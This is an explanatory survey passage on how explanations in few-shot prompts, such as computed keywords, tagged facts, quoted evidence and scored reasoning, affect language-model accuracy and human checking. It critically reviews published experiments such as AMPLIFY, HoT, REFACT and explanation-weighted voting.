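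Prompting a recent model to reason before it writes code can make the code worse, even though the model is good at reasoning. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026) reports that chain-of-thought prompts lowered GPT-5-mini's score on a set of programming problems from 55.2 to 49.0, and GPT-5-nano's from 21.9 to 17.6. It suggests that these models do well when they start on the code directly, and that a separate reasoning stage adds a transition where they can go wrong.

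## Extraction-based explanations in few-shot prompts

On math problems, free-form explanations in a prompt help mainly by demonstrating intermediate steps. A highlight can't do this, because it contains only words from the question. For the problem about Leah's chocolates, it could mark 32, 42 and 35, but not 74, the sum of the first two. If highlights help, it must be in another way, perhaps by drawing the model's attention to a detail it would otherwise neglect. A program can compute highlights, so nobody has to write explanations by hand.

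### How AMPLIFY builds a prompt

Krishna, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models*, introduced a method called AMPLIFY, which fills a few-shot prompt with computed keywords. They wanted to improve GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but outsiders can't compute gradients for these models. They therefore took the keywords from a much smaller open model, the proxy. The method has four steps:

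1. Choose a proxy. The default was GPT-2, with about 125 million parameters, fine-tuned on the task.
2. Run the large model on a validation set, which is a set of solved examples kept apart from the test. Keep the examples it gets wrong, and rank them by how strongly the proxy prefers the wrong label.
3. For each top-ranked example, score every word by its influence on the proxy's probability for the correct label, and keep the five highest-scoring words.
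4. Put these words into a fixed sentence between the example and its label.

The ranking in step 2 uses what Krishna and colleagues call the misclassification confidence score. If $f(x)$ gives the proxy's probabilities for the input $x$, $\hat{y}$ is the wrong label and $y$ the correct one, the score is

$$\text{MCS}(x) = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x)_{y}$$

The paper uses the film review "RRR movie has a great story and amazing visuals" as an example; the numbers here are made up. Suppose the large model wrongly labels the review negative, and the proxy gives negative a probability of 0.85 and positive 0.15. The review's score is the difference, 0.70. Suppose the large model also gets another review wrong, and the proxy gives the wrong label 0.55 and the correct one 0.45. That review scores only 0.10, so the RRR review goes into the prompt first.

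The next step scores each word by gradient × input for the label "positive". GPT-2 splits some words into pieces, so the method averages their scores. If "visuals" consists of two pieces with scores of 0.14 and 0.06, the word gets 0.10.

| RRR | movie | has | a | great | story | and | amazing | visuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.10 |

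The five highest scores belong to "great", "amazing", "story", "visuals" and "movie". The finished prompt looks like this:

```
Review: RRR movie has a great story and amazing visuals.
The key words: great, amazing, story, visuals and movie are
important clues to predict positive as the correct answer.
Answer: positive

(more examples in the same format)

Review: The plot drags but the acting is superb.
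```

The large model continues the prompt by writing its own keyword sentence for the last review, then the label. Nobody computes attributions for that review, so the keywords are a self-explanation in the explain-then-predict format and may differ from the words an attribution method would pick.

The keywords in the examples don't explain the large model's behavior either. They come from a different model, a fine-tuned GPT-2, and are the words that favor a label to which GPT-2 often gave a low probability. GPT-2 also did poorly on most of the tasks. It scored 47.2% on Snarks, where the task is to pick the sarcastic sentence from a pair, and 29.1% on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question.

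### Whether the keywords or the choice of examples helped

Krishna and colleagues tested AMPLIFY on seven tasks. Besides Snarks and CommonsenseQA, these covered judgments about causes, comic misspellings of film and artist names, logical fallacies, translation errors and coin flips. The table shows average accuracy in percent. The methods in the last four rows all use keywords and differ in how the researchers chose the examples.

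| Prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 56.8 | 60.8 |
| Chain of thought | 58.0 | 62.9 |
| Keywords, random examples | 59.3 | 62.0 |
| Keywords, examples with the most faithful highlights | 64.3 | 69.7 |
| Keywords, lowest misclassification scores | 65.4 | 69.8 |
| Keywords, highest misclassification scores (AMPLIFY) | 67.2 | 72.7 |

The published average of 58.0 for GPT-3 with chain of thought seems to be a mistake, since the seven individual scores average 59.4. AMPLIFY still scores clearly higher. It improved on the answer-only prompt for every task, but the gains varied widely. GPT-3.5 gained 17.6 points on translation errors but only 2.2 on CommonsenseQA. The Snarks scores fit a test set of 36 questions, so the gain of 16.6 points there amounts to only six more correct answers.

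Krishna and colleagues attribute the improvement to the keywords, which they say help the model pick up signals it would otherwise miss. In one of their examples, a machine short-circuits only if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at once. Only the black wire is ever supposed to touch it, but one day both do. GPT-3.5 was asked whether a typical person would say that the red wire caused the short circuit. It answered wrongly with the answer-only and chain-of-thought prompts. With AMPLIFY, it listed "red wire" and "never supposed" among the clues and answered correctly.

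The results for random examples make this account doubtful, because most of the improvement appeared only when the researchers changed which examples were in the prompt. With randomly chosen examples, adding keywords to the answers raised GPT-3's score by only 2.5 points and GPT-3.5's by only 1.2. Selecting examples by misclassification score then added another 7.9 and 10.7 points, respectively.

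The proxy's confidence mattered less than this suggests, because the examples with the lowest scores did almost as well as those with the highest. Random examples did worse than both, which is odd because a random draw from the same pool should perform somewhere in between. One possible reason is that the random examples came from the whole validation set, including questions the large model had answered correctly, but Krishna and colleagues don't make this clear.

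Neither the main results nor the appendix includes a prompt with the selected examples and no keywords, which would show how much the selection achieves by itself. The answer-only and chain-of-thought prompts follow earlier work and contain other examples. Raising the number of examples from five to ten, with five keywords each, also added 2.2 points for GPT-3 and 3.2 for GPT-3.5.

The best evidence that the keywords help comes from varying their number. With five examples in the prompt, increasing the keywords per example from two to five raised GPT-3's average from 60.4% to 64.5% and GPT-3.5's from 66.0% to 69.4%. If the examples stayed the same, the extra keywords must have helped. With ten examples, going from five keywords to seven made almost no difference.

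The keywords didn't need to be especially faithful. Krishna and colleagues built prompts from the examples whose highlights did best on a test similar to the deletion tests, run on the proxy model. These prompts did worse than prompts built from examples chosen by misclassification score. The attribution method also mattered little. Across four gradient-based methods, the average ranged from 64.9% to 67.3% for GPT-3 and from 68.6% to 72.5% for GPT-3.5.

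The proxy's training made a larger difference. With a GPT-2 that had not been fine-tuned, GPT-3.5 averaged 65.4% instead of 72.7%, and on three of the seven tasks it scored lower than with answers alone. Krishna and colleagues still suggest that fine-tuning may often be unnecessary, and they found that a larger GPT-2 without fine-tuning recovered some of the loss. Because the proxy both ranks the examples and supplies the keywords, these results can't show how much each role contributed.

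AMPLIFY improves accuracy on math problems much less than chain of thought does. On GSM8K, answer-only prompts scored 22.7%, AMPLIFY 27.4% and chain of thought 43.5%. Krishna and colleagues expected this because attribution methods aren't designed to explain multi-step reasoning, and don't present AMPLIFY as a replacement for chain of thought on such problems.

### The same examples with different explanations

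Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2024), in *Self-AMPLIFY*, came closer to the missing comparison. They used models of up to 7 billion parameters, which are small enough for attribution methods to run on the model itself, so no proxy is necessary. A prompt usually had eight solved examples, all of which the model had previously answered correctly or all of which it had previously got wrong. The researchers then compared several explanations for the same examples:

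- Keywords from DeepLift, an attribution method that passes contributions backward through the network and measures them against a neutral input, here one with padding in place of the question.
- Keywords from KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP.
- Keywords that the model listed itself when given the correct answer.
- A three-step written explanation, also produced by the model when given the correct answer.

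They also tested the original AMPLIFY, which uses BERT as the proxy, and Auto-CoT, in which the model reasons about each example without knowing the correct answer. The table averages their published scores, in percent, over five datasets and both ways of choosing examples.

| Explanation in the examples | Mistral 7B | Zephyr 7B | Gemma 7B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 | 50.8 | 52.9 | 40.6 |
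| Keywords from BERT (AMPLIFY) | 58.0 | 58.0 | 53.8 | 40.2 |
| Keywords from DeepLift | 61.1 | 57.6 | 57.0 | 39.1 |
| Auto-CoT | 60.7 | 56.4 | 53.8 | 39.2 |
| Written after seeing the answer | 65.4 | 59.2 | 61.0 | 41.6 |

The scores without explanations differ between the two ways of choosing examples, so those prompts evidently contained the selected examples too. The first row is therefore the control that AMPLIFY lacked. DeepLift keywords added between 4 and 8 points for the three larger models, so keywords can help when the examples stay the same. Neither these keywords nor the other explanations helped Gemma 2B.

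Choosing examples that the model had answered incorrectly didn't help by itself. Without explanations, the three larger models averaged 51.6% with such examples and 53.2% with ones they had answered correctly. With DeepLift keywords, the averages were 58.6% and 58.5%. This is evidence against the idea that a model's past mistakes make good examples in general. It doesn't fully settle the question about AMPLIFY, because Bhan and colleagues didn't rank the mistakes by misclassification score or test GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

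They tested whether it matters which words the prompt names. Over ten runs with Mistral, keywords chosen by KernelSHAP, DeepLift and the model itself led to average accuracies of 57.5%, 57.7% and 57.6%, about 3 points higher than the 54.6% for randomly chosen words. The method of choosing keywords made almost no difference, although Fayyaz and colleagues had found that a model's own list is usually a worse guide to its behavior than gradient scores. A word can be a useful clue to the right answer even if it had little influence on the model.

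Written explanations did better than keywords when the two were compared directly. Two of the five datasets had fewer than 40 test questions each, so a few answers can shift the averages. On the other three, with about 300 questions each, written explanations beat DeepLift keywords in 15 of 18 comparisons among the larger models, by an average of 2.8 points. Auto-CoT, which is also free-form, did worse, but mainly on examples the model had previously got wrong, where it can put faulty reasoning and a wrong answer into the prompt. On examples the model had answered correctly, Auto-CoT averaged 59.3% and DeepLift keywords 58.5%.

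One question shows how a keyword prompt can fail. Bailey was not doing well at work but wanted to change perspective to feel better, and the task is to describe Bailey as confident or worried. With one type of keyword prompt, the model listed words such as "but", "wanted" and "describe", and concluded that they didn't provide enough information to answer. With another, it listed "not doing" and "work" and correctly answered "worried".

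Bhan and colleagues recommend written explanations when the goal is accuracy, and attribution keywords when someone needs to check faithfulness, because keywords are easier to test. This advice applies only to the explanations in the prompt's examples. When the model answers a new question, it writes the keywords itself, and the researchers leave comparing those keywords with attributions computed afterward for future work. They also warn that they didn't assess the quality of any of the explanations.

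*LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava, 2026) compared prompts with and without attributions. Qwen 2.5 7B predicted which of 300 hospital patients would develop acute kidney injury. It scored 49.0% with no help and 52.0% when the prompt named the five factors that a conventional prediction model had relied on most. With four solved examples it scored 68.3%, and with both it scored 75.3%. Without examples, Qwen repeated the factors it had been given but hardly changed its predictions.

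The 7-point gain from adding attributions to the examples probably overstates how much highlights can help. Dasula and colleagues gave Qwen attributions for the patient it was judging, including whether each of five factors raised or lowered the risk. Those five directions would often have revealed the conventional model's prediction, which was correct for 82% of the patients.

### Tagging facts in the question

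A list of keywords doesn't show how to use them. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines highlights with reasoning in a method called Highlighted Chain of Thought. The model first repeats the question with numbered tags around the key facts, then reasons step by step, putting the same tags around each mention of those facts. Software can turn the tags into colors so that a reader can match each statement with its source. This format is close to Hartmann and Sonntag's semi-structured explanations.

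In one test problem, four numbers add up to 10 and the task is to maximize a product, but the question also fixes the value of every number. A response in the tagged format might look like this:

```
Question: a + b + c + d = 10. Find the maximum value of
ab²c³d⁴ if a = 10 and b = c = d = 0.
```

Reformatted question: a + b + c + d = 10. Find the
<fact1>maximum value of ab²c³d⁴</fact1> if
<fact2>a = 10 and b = c = d = 0</fact2>.

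Answer: Since <fact2>a = 10 and b = c = d = 0</fact2>,
<fact1>the product</fact1> is 10 × 0 × 0 × 0 = 0.
```

With ordinary chain of thought, Gemini 1.5 Flash ignored the fixed values and solved the familiar version of the problem, giving an answer above 27,000. It answered 0 with the new format.

The prompts contained eight solved examples. To make them, Nguyen and colleagues tagged 15 examples by hand, counting a phrase as a key fact if the question couldn't be answered without it. GPT-4o then tagged eight examples from each dataset, following these hand-tagged ones. The plain chain-of-thought prompts had the same questions and reasoning without the tags, so this comparison avoids AMPLIFY's problem of differing examples.

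The researchers tested five models from 2024 on 22 tasks. Compared with plain chain of thought, the tagged format raised average accuracy by 2.6 points on arithmetic, 2.6 on question answering and reading, 2.5 on logic, and 2.0 on a set of hard tasks, some with very long questions. The largest gains were on well-known puzzles and math problems with an added condition that changes the answer, like the one above. Nguyen and colleagues report an average gain of 11.4 points on these, but they list one model's average for plain chain of thought as 40.5 when it should be 50.0. The individual scores imply an average gain of 9.0 points.

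In addition to chain of thought, the format has the model repeat the question and tag it. The researchers tested the repetition and the tagging separately on six datasets. The table gives average accuracy in percent for two of the four models.

| Prompt | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 78.2 | 81.7 |
| Question repeated, no tags | 82.9 | 82.6 |
| Tags in the question only | 83.0 | 82.7 |
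| Tags in the answer only | 82.0 | 83.3 |
| Tags in both | 83.8 | 86.9 |

For Flash, repeating the question without tags brought most of the gain. For Pro, the tags seem to matter more, but this depends on one algebra dataset, AQUA, where repeating the question lowered the score from 83% to 70%. On the other five datasets, Pro averaged 81.4% with plain chain of thought, 85.1% with repetition and 86.4% with tags in both places.

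The tags contributed more in a broader test. Over 17 datasets and five runs, the two Gemini models averaged 85.4% with chain of thought, 85.9% with repetition and 87.2% with the full format. Repetition therefore accounts for less than a third of the full format's improvement over chain of thought.

Nguyen and colleagues also moved the tags in the examples' answers to random phrases. Accuracy fell by 2.1 points on average but stayed 1.2 points above plain chain of thought. So the match between tagged facts and reasoning matters, though some of the benefit remains without it. The models may still have tagged sensible phrases in new questions, so this test doesn't fully remove the effect of good tags.

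Repeating the question makes responses much longer. On one set of reading questions, the average response grew from 62 tokens (words or word pieces) to 469, mostly because of the repeated passage. Less capable models also had trouble with the format. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.2 points lower with it on average over 13 datasets. It often tagged results it had calculated itself, and it copied examples from the prompt in 16% of its answers on one dataset.

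Training can teach small models the format. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 3,200 responses from Gemini 1.5 Pro. On five datasets not used in training, its average accuracy rose from 21.3% to 32.9% with tagged responses, but fell to 16.7% with plain chains of thought.

The prompt has been tested only on older models. Strong newer models often gain little from solved examples, so the results may not carry over to them.

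### How highlights affect readers

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether highlights help people check a model's answers. They collected 120 tagged responses to arithmetic and reading questions, half of them correct, and made a second version of each without the tags. The 63 participants, all students, saw either highlighted or plain responses and had up to two minutes to decide whether each was correct. Because the wording was identical, any difference should come from the highlighting.

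| Responses | Average time | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 62 seconds | 78.8% | 72.2% |
| Highlighted | 47 seconds | 84.5% | 54.8% |

Highlights cut the time people took by about a quarter but made them more willing to accept any answer. Acceptance rose by about 6 percentage points for correct answers and 17 for wrong ones. On this balanced set, people judged about 70% of answers correctly with highlights and 76% without them.

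The researchers recorded a rejection whenever someone ran out of time, which may have exaggerated this effect. People with plain responses were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often, which would raise their rejection rate for both correct and wrong answers.

Two of the wrong answers that people accepted show how highlights can mislead. One question asked how many field goals a football player kicked in the fourth quarter. The model highlighted two of them and answered 2, but the passage also mentioned a third, at the end of the game. A reader who checked only the highlighted text would have found nothing wrong. In the other case, the model highlighted the right numbers but calculated 17 × 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097, and the highlights didn't help readers check the multiplication.

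Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights still help overall, because models are usually right. They estimate a reader's accuracy as

$$P = M_c H_c + (1 - M_c) H_i$$

where $M_c$ is the share of the model's answers that are correct, and $H_c$ and $H_i$ are the reader's accuracy on correct and wrong answers. With the figures in the table, highlights raise $P$ whenever the model is right more than about 75% of the time. For a model that is right 90% of the time, readers would score 81.5% with highlights and 78.2% without.

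That is a poor measure of how useful the checking is. A reader who accepted every answer from this model without checking would score 90%. People check answers mainly to find the wrong ones, and they would catch about seven out of ten wrong answers in plain responses and between five and six in highlighted ones. The time saved may be worth this if errors do little harm, but in medicine or law it probably isn't. Nguyen and colleagues warn that highlights can create false confidence in such fields.

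### Quoting evidence inside the reasoning

Repeating a whole question is impractical when it comes with a hundred pages of text. *REFACT* (Jin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trains models to quote only the passages they need. Whenever a reasoning step depends on the text, the model copies the relevant words between numbered evidence tags, then continues the sentence with what follows from them. A quotation can be a name, a phrase or several sentences. The method doesn't use solved examples in the prompt because the model learns the format during training.

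The researchers had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1, write reasoning with quotations for questions whose supporting facts were already known. They hid the relevant passages in long unrelated documents and fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on the results. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward made up of four parts:

$$R = 0.1\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{acc}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{trace}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{ans}}$$

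The first two parts reward correct formatting and a correct answer. $R_{\text{trace}}$ requires the quotations to come from the known supporting facts, so invented quotations earn no reward. $R_{\text{ans}}$ requires another model to find the correct answer from the quotations alone. This is similar to the sufficiency test for highlights, but it is a training goal and the reader is a different model. It therefore rewards quotations that are enough to support the answer, whether or not the original model used them to reach it.

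The table shows average F1 scores on five sets of questions about long documents. F1 here measures word overlap with the correct answer.

| Training | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 56.0 |
| Fine-tuning on answers only | 52.2 | 56.3 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning with quotations | 54.1 | 57.0 |
| The same, without numbers on the tags | 52.9 | 56.1 |
| Fine-tuning, then rewards for format and accuracy | 54.8 | 57.5 |
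| With the reward for traceable quotations added | 54.4 | 56.5 |
| With the reward for sufficient quotations also added | 55.3 | 58.4 |

The gains are modest, but the trained models also reasoned more briefly, with the average falling from 969 tokens to 401 for the smaller model and from 1,177 to 677 for the larger. Rewarding traceable quotations slightly lowered the scores, but rewarding sufficient ones more than offset the drop. On a harder benchmark, LongBench v2, the full method didn't improve accuracy (27.6% against 27.7% for the smaller model and 35.4% against 35.9% for the larger), although responses were again much shorter.

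As with AMPLIFY, a useful control is missing. Jin and colleagues didn't fine-tune the models on Gemini's reasoning without the quotations, so some of the improvement may come from imitating a stronger model. They did compare their method with CARE, an earlier method that also trains models to include evidence in their reasoning. CARE scored 52.3 and 56.2 on the same questions, and its reasoning was two to four times as long.

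One question was which body of water is near the birthplace of the footballer George Mills. An untrained Qwen3 model found that Mills was born in Deptford, on the River Thames, but then considered other local waterways and answered "Deptford Creek". The trained model quoted the sentence about the birthplace and the one placing Deptford on the Thames, then gave the expected answer, "River Thames".

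Tests with passages altered to contradict well-known facts give more direct evidence that the trained models rely on the text. On the simplest of these questions, the smaller model gave its memorized answer 17.1% of the time before training and 11.6% afterward. For the larger model, the rate fell from 20.8% to 13.1%. Readers can also easily look up exact quotations in the source, but Jin and colleagues didn't test whether quotations help people catch more errors.

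## Using generated explanations to judge and combine answers

A model's explanation can be useful even when writing it doesn't improve the answer. If the explanation contains a false statement, the answer is more likely to be wrong, so a program can reject that answer or give it less weight. Ye and Durrett developed this idea in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, after finding that explanations in the prompt did little to improve the accuracy of most models they tested.

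### Explanations on three reading tasks

Ye and Durrett used three tasks that require reasoning about a text, with 250 test questions each. In one, which they built from templates, each question comes with eight short sentences, such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle", and asks, for example, who hangs out with a student. The sentences mention each activity and each job equally often, so a model has to combine two facts to find the answer.

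Each HotpotQA question draws on two paragraphs and comes with two misleading ones. Ye and Durrett chose the questions so that GPT-3 had answered half of them wrongly. The remaining task was e-SNLI. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over several random choices of solved examples.

| Task | Explanations in the examples | OPT 175B | GPT-3 | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
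| Synthetic | None | 40.5 | 49.5 | 54.8 | 72.0 |
| | Before the answer | 29.6 | 47.1 | 58.5 | 86.9 |
| | After the answer | 40.2 | 51.3 | 53.6 | 81.1 |
| HotpotQA | None | 49.7 | 49.1 | 53.2 | 77.7 |
| | Before the answer | 52.6 | 54.1 | 58.2 | 82.4 |
| | After the answer | 43.3 | 48.7 | 51.5 | 77.2 |
| e-SNLI | None | 44.0 | 43.3 | 56.8 | 69.1 |
| | Before the answer | 39.3 | 40.4 | 41.8 | 75.6 |
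| | After the answer | 43.4 | 48.7 | 59.4 | 69.4 |

Explanations lowered the first three models' accuracy in 11 of 18 comparisons, although Ye and Durrett describe the gains for these models as small to moderate. The gains appear mainly when one picks the better placement of the explanation for each task. Only text-davinci-002 benefited clearly, and OpenAI had not published enough about it to show why.

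The largest loss was 15 points, for text-davinci-001 on e-SNLI with the explanation first. Some explanations in this format ignored the premise. In one case, the premise described two construction workers in a truck and the hypothesis described two people outside a truck. The model called the hypothesis true "because two people are outside a truck".

### False explanations and answers that don't follow

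Ye and Durrett checked whether the input supports the generated explanations (factuality) and whether the explanations entail the answers (consistency). An explanation can pass both checks without being faithful, because neither check covers how the model reached its answer.

One HotpotQA question asks how many chapters Yōko Shōji's most famous manga has. The text gives the number 24 for that manga, *Seito Shokun!*, and 64 for a different title. The model wrote that *Seito Shokun!* has 64 chapters and answered 64, so its explanation was consistent but not factual. Another question asks whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older. The model correctly stated that Atzerodt was born in 1835 and Johnson in 1808, then answered Atzerodt, so its explanation was factual but inconsistent with its answer.

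Explanations were usually more consistent than factual. When text-davinci-001 answered first on the synthetic task, 95.2% of its explanations were consistent but only 51.6% were factual. On HotpotQA with the explanation first, the figures were 91.2% and 79.6%.

This combination makes a false explanation informative. Asked who calls a governor, one model answered "Tiffany, because Nicholas is a governor and Tiffany calls Nicholas". Tiffany does call Nicholas, but Nicholas is a musician. No true explanation could support the answer "Tiffany", so once the model had given it, the explanation could be consistent only by including something false. When text-davinci-001 gave its answer first, the factuality of its explanation matched the correctness of its answer in 89.6% of cases. When it gave its explanation first, the two matched in 66.5% of cases, and only 64.8% of its explanations were consistent.

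### Rejecting answers with false explanations

In the synthetic task, a program can check factuality by looking for both parts of the explanation in the text. Ye and Durrett checked text-davinci-001's five most probable answers, in order, until they found one with a factual explanation. In the governor example, this would reject "Tiffany" because the text doesn't contain "Nicholas is a governor". Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%.

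The task makes this unusually easy. A program that also checked whether the explanation matched the question could answer the question without a language model. The result shows that false explanations can reveal wrong answers, but ordinary questions lack such a reliable checker.

### Word overlap and a calibrator

For the other two tasks, Ye and Durrett estimated factuality from shared words. On HotpotQA, the score for one sentence $E$ of an explanation is the largest share of its words that appear in any single paragraph $P$:

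$$v(E) = \max_P \frac{|E \cap P|}{|E|}$$

The explanation gets the score of its lowest-scoring sentence, since one false sentence makes it nonfactual. On e-SNLI, the score is the share of the explanation's words that appear in the premise.

A small model called a calibrator then combines this score $v$ with the language model's probabilities for the labels, $p$:

$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(W[p; v] + b)$$

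The brackets join $p$ and $v$ into one list. The weights $W$ and constants $b$ turn the list into one number per label, and softmax converts those numbers into probabilities. Training fits $W$ and $b$ to labeled examples, and the extra examples don't need human-written explanations.

Suppose the model gives entailment a probability of 0.50, neutral 0.40 and contradiction 0.10. A made-up calibrator multiplies each probability by four, then adds $2v - 1$ to the result for entailment, where $v$ is the explanation's overlap score. If $v$ is 0.1, the three results are 1.2, 1.6 and 0.4. Softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.34, 0.51 and 0.15, so the answer changes from entailment to neutral. If $v$ is 0.6, the result for entailment is 2.2 and its new probability is 0.58, so the answer stays the same.

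With 128 labeled examples, text-davinci-001's accuracy on e-SNLI rose from 56.8% for the prompt without explanations to 68.5%. Adding explanations after the answers in the prompt raised accuracy to 59.4%, and a calibrator that used only the label probabilities raised it to 65.4%. The overlap score added the remaining 3.1 points of the 11.7-point gain, and it added nothing with only 32 labeled examples.

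On HotpotQA, Ye and Durrett used the calibrator to adjust the model's confidence without changing its answers. They measured average accuracy as the model answered a growing share of the questions, starting with those it was most confident about. With 64 labeled examples, the calibrator raised this score from 64.4 to 68.8.

The overlap score is higher for free-form explanations that stay close to the input, as extraction-based explanations must. A sentence copied from the premise would get the maximum score of 1. In the grandmother pair, the premise is "A woman in a wheelchair follows a toddler". The correct explanation "The woman may not be his grandmother" shares only the word "woman" with the premise and scores 1/7, or 0.14. The unsupported explanation "A woman follows her grandson" shares three of its five words with the premise and scores 0.60.

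A single false detail also barely changes the word-overlap score. In the manga example, writing 64 instead of 24 changes only one word. Ye and Durrett acknowledge that the score is a weak signal and suggest that a language model could assess explanations instead.

### Majority voting

Another way to find unreliable answers is to have the model answer the same question several times. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled many chains of thought for each question and took the most common answer. If $a_1, \dots, a_m$ are the sampled answers, the method picks

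$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

where $\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$ is 1 if the $i$-th answer is $a$ and 0 otherwise. The researchers call this self-consistency, which isn't the property that Parcalabescu and Frank measured. The method assumes that different correct solutions lead to the same answer, while mistakes lead to many different ones.

With 40 samples per question, PaLM 540B's accuracy rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K and from 79.0% to 80.7% on CommonsenseQA. CommonsenseQA questions have only five options, so wrong answers can coincide more easily.

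Majority voting does not use the content of the explanations. Wang and colleagues tried weighting each answer by the probability the model assigned to the whole output, adjusted for length. This scored 74.1% on GSM8K, no better than the plain vote, because the model assigned similar probabilities to all its solutions.

### The explanation-aware soft ensemble

Yu and colleagues weight each answer by a score for its explanation. Their method, the explanation-aware soft ensemble, samples nine answers with explanations for each question and has the same language model score each explanation. Suppose two of three sampled answers are A, with explanations scored 0.2 and 0.3, and the third is B, with an explanation scored 0.9. A majority vote picks A, but the weighted vote picks B by 0.9 to 0.5.

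To score an explanation $e_j$ for an item $x$, the researchers ask the model whether the explanation is a good one. The score is the probability that the model's reply is "yes":

$$\omega_j = p(\text{yes} \mid x, e_j)$$

The scoring prompt contains examples of good and bad explanations. The good ones are the human-written explanations that the method already uses in its prompts. To get bad ones without further human work, Yu and colleagues have the model explain and answer the solved examples, then keep explanations that led to a wrong answer. If $e_{ij}$ is the $j$-th explanation generated for example $i$, $p_{ij}$ the answer that followed it and $y_i$ the correct answer, the bad explanations are

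$$\mathcal{N}_i = \{e_{ij} : p_{ij} \neq y_i\}$$

The prompt pairs one of these, chosen at random, with the human explanation for the same example. Generating the explanation before the answer matters because when the model answered first, it sometimes wrote a reasonable explanation after a wrong answer, and the method then labeled that explanation bad.

The "soft" part of the method corrects for chance in the sampling. In 10% to 15% of cases, the sampled answer wasn't the most probable one given the model's explanation. In one e-SNLI pair, a firefighter stands in front of his truck, and the hypothesis puts the man in front of an ambulance. One explanation was "Ambulances are not fire trucks". The sampled label was neutral, although the model gave contradiction a probability of 0.61 and neutral only 0.37. Yu and colleagues add up each label's probabilities across explanations instead of counting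 sampled answers. For this pair, a majority vote picks neutral with four of nine votes, but the summed probabilities favor contradiction, with 4.07 against 2.70 for neutral and 2.11 for entailment.

The full method combines both parts, with $D$ again standing for the solved examples in the prompt:

$$\tilde{y} = \arg\max_y \sum_{j=1}^{N} \omega_j \; p(y \mid x, e_j, D)$$

### How much the explanation scores add

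Yu and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets of sentence pairs and questions. The table shows average accuracy in percent for three models, including results for versions of the method that use only one of its two parts.

| Method | PaLM 2-S | PaLM 2-L | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 60.3 | 79.1 | 42.3 |
| One explanation, then the answer | 64.9 | 79.3 | 46.2 |
| Majority vote | 69.2 | 82.2 | 49.8 |
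| Explanation scores only | 70.7 | 83.2 | 49.9 |
| Label probabilities only | 71.4 | 83.8 | 52.8 |
| Both | 71.9 | 84.4 | 53.3 |

The full method beat majority voting by 2 to 4 points, but most of this gain came from the label probabilities. Adding the explanation scores improved the result by only about half a point. For Llama 2, the explanation scores alone were barely better than a majority vote, perhaps because the model was too weak to judge its own explanations.

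The way of scoring mattered too. The next table shows PaLM 2-S's accuracy with different weights and without the label probabilities.

| Source of the weights | e-SNLI | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (majority vote) | 68.7 | 83.5 |
| The model, with good and bad examples | 69.8 | 83.7 |
| The model, comparing pairs of explanations | 69.3 | 83.0 |
| The model, without examples | 66.8 | 81.4 |
| Word overlap | 67.7 | 82.7 |
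| A separate model trained on entailment | 64.9 | 82.2 |

Only the scorer with good and bad examples beat the plain vote on both datasets, and on OpenBookQA the difference was about one question in 500. Weighting votes poorly can therefore give worse results than not weighting them.

The e-SNLI pair about the "IT guy" shows how close a weighted vote can be. Four of the nine sampled answers were entailment, three were neutral and two were contradiction, so a majority vote gives the wrong answer, entailment. The explanation scores add up to 1.85 for neutral, 1.78 for entailment and 0.92 for contradiction, so the weighted vote gives the correct answer, neutral.

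The individual scores don't closely track factuality, though. The invented claim that the man on the computer is the IT guy scored 0.468, while "The two people were sitting and talking", which is true but incomplete, got the lowest score, 0.369. If that explanation had also scored 0.468, entailment would have won 1.88 to 1.85.

The scorer learns to recognize explanations that lead to correct answers, whether or not the explanations are true. Yu and colleagues also found that its scores agreed with human judgments better than word overlap or the entailment model did. But they gave the raters the correct answer and asked which explanation would lead to it, so this comparison doesn't test whether the explanations are true either.

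### When a false explanation is convincing

A weighted vote fails if the scorer rates a fluent false explanation higher than a clumsy true one. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested how easily this happens. Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions, 23% of them correctly, and other models judged each answer with or without its reasoning. The results below are converted into percentages of the wrong and correct answers.

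| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without reasoning | With reasoning | Correct answers rejected, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 86 | 16 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58 | 74 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 29 | 11 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45 | 23 | 9 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 | 8 | 9 | 44 |

Weaker judges accepted wrong answers much more often when they were shown the reasoning. For example, when asked who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video is, Qwen3-8B named the wrong woman after a long, coherent chain of thought that began by placing the song on the wrong album. Weak judges accepted this answer once they saw the chain of thought.

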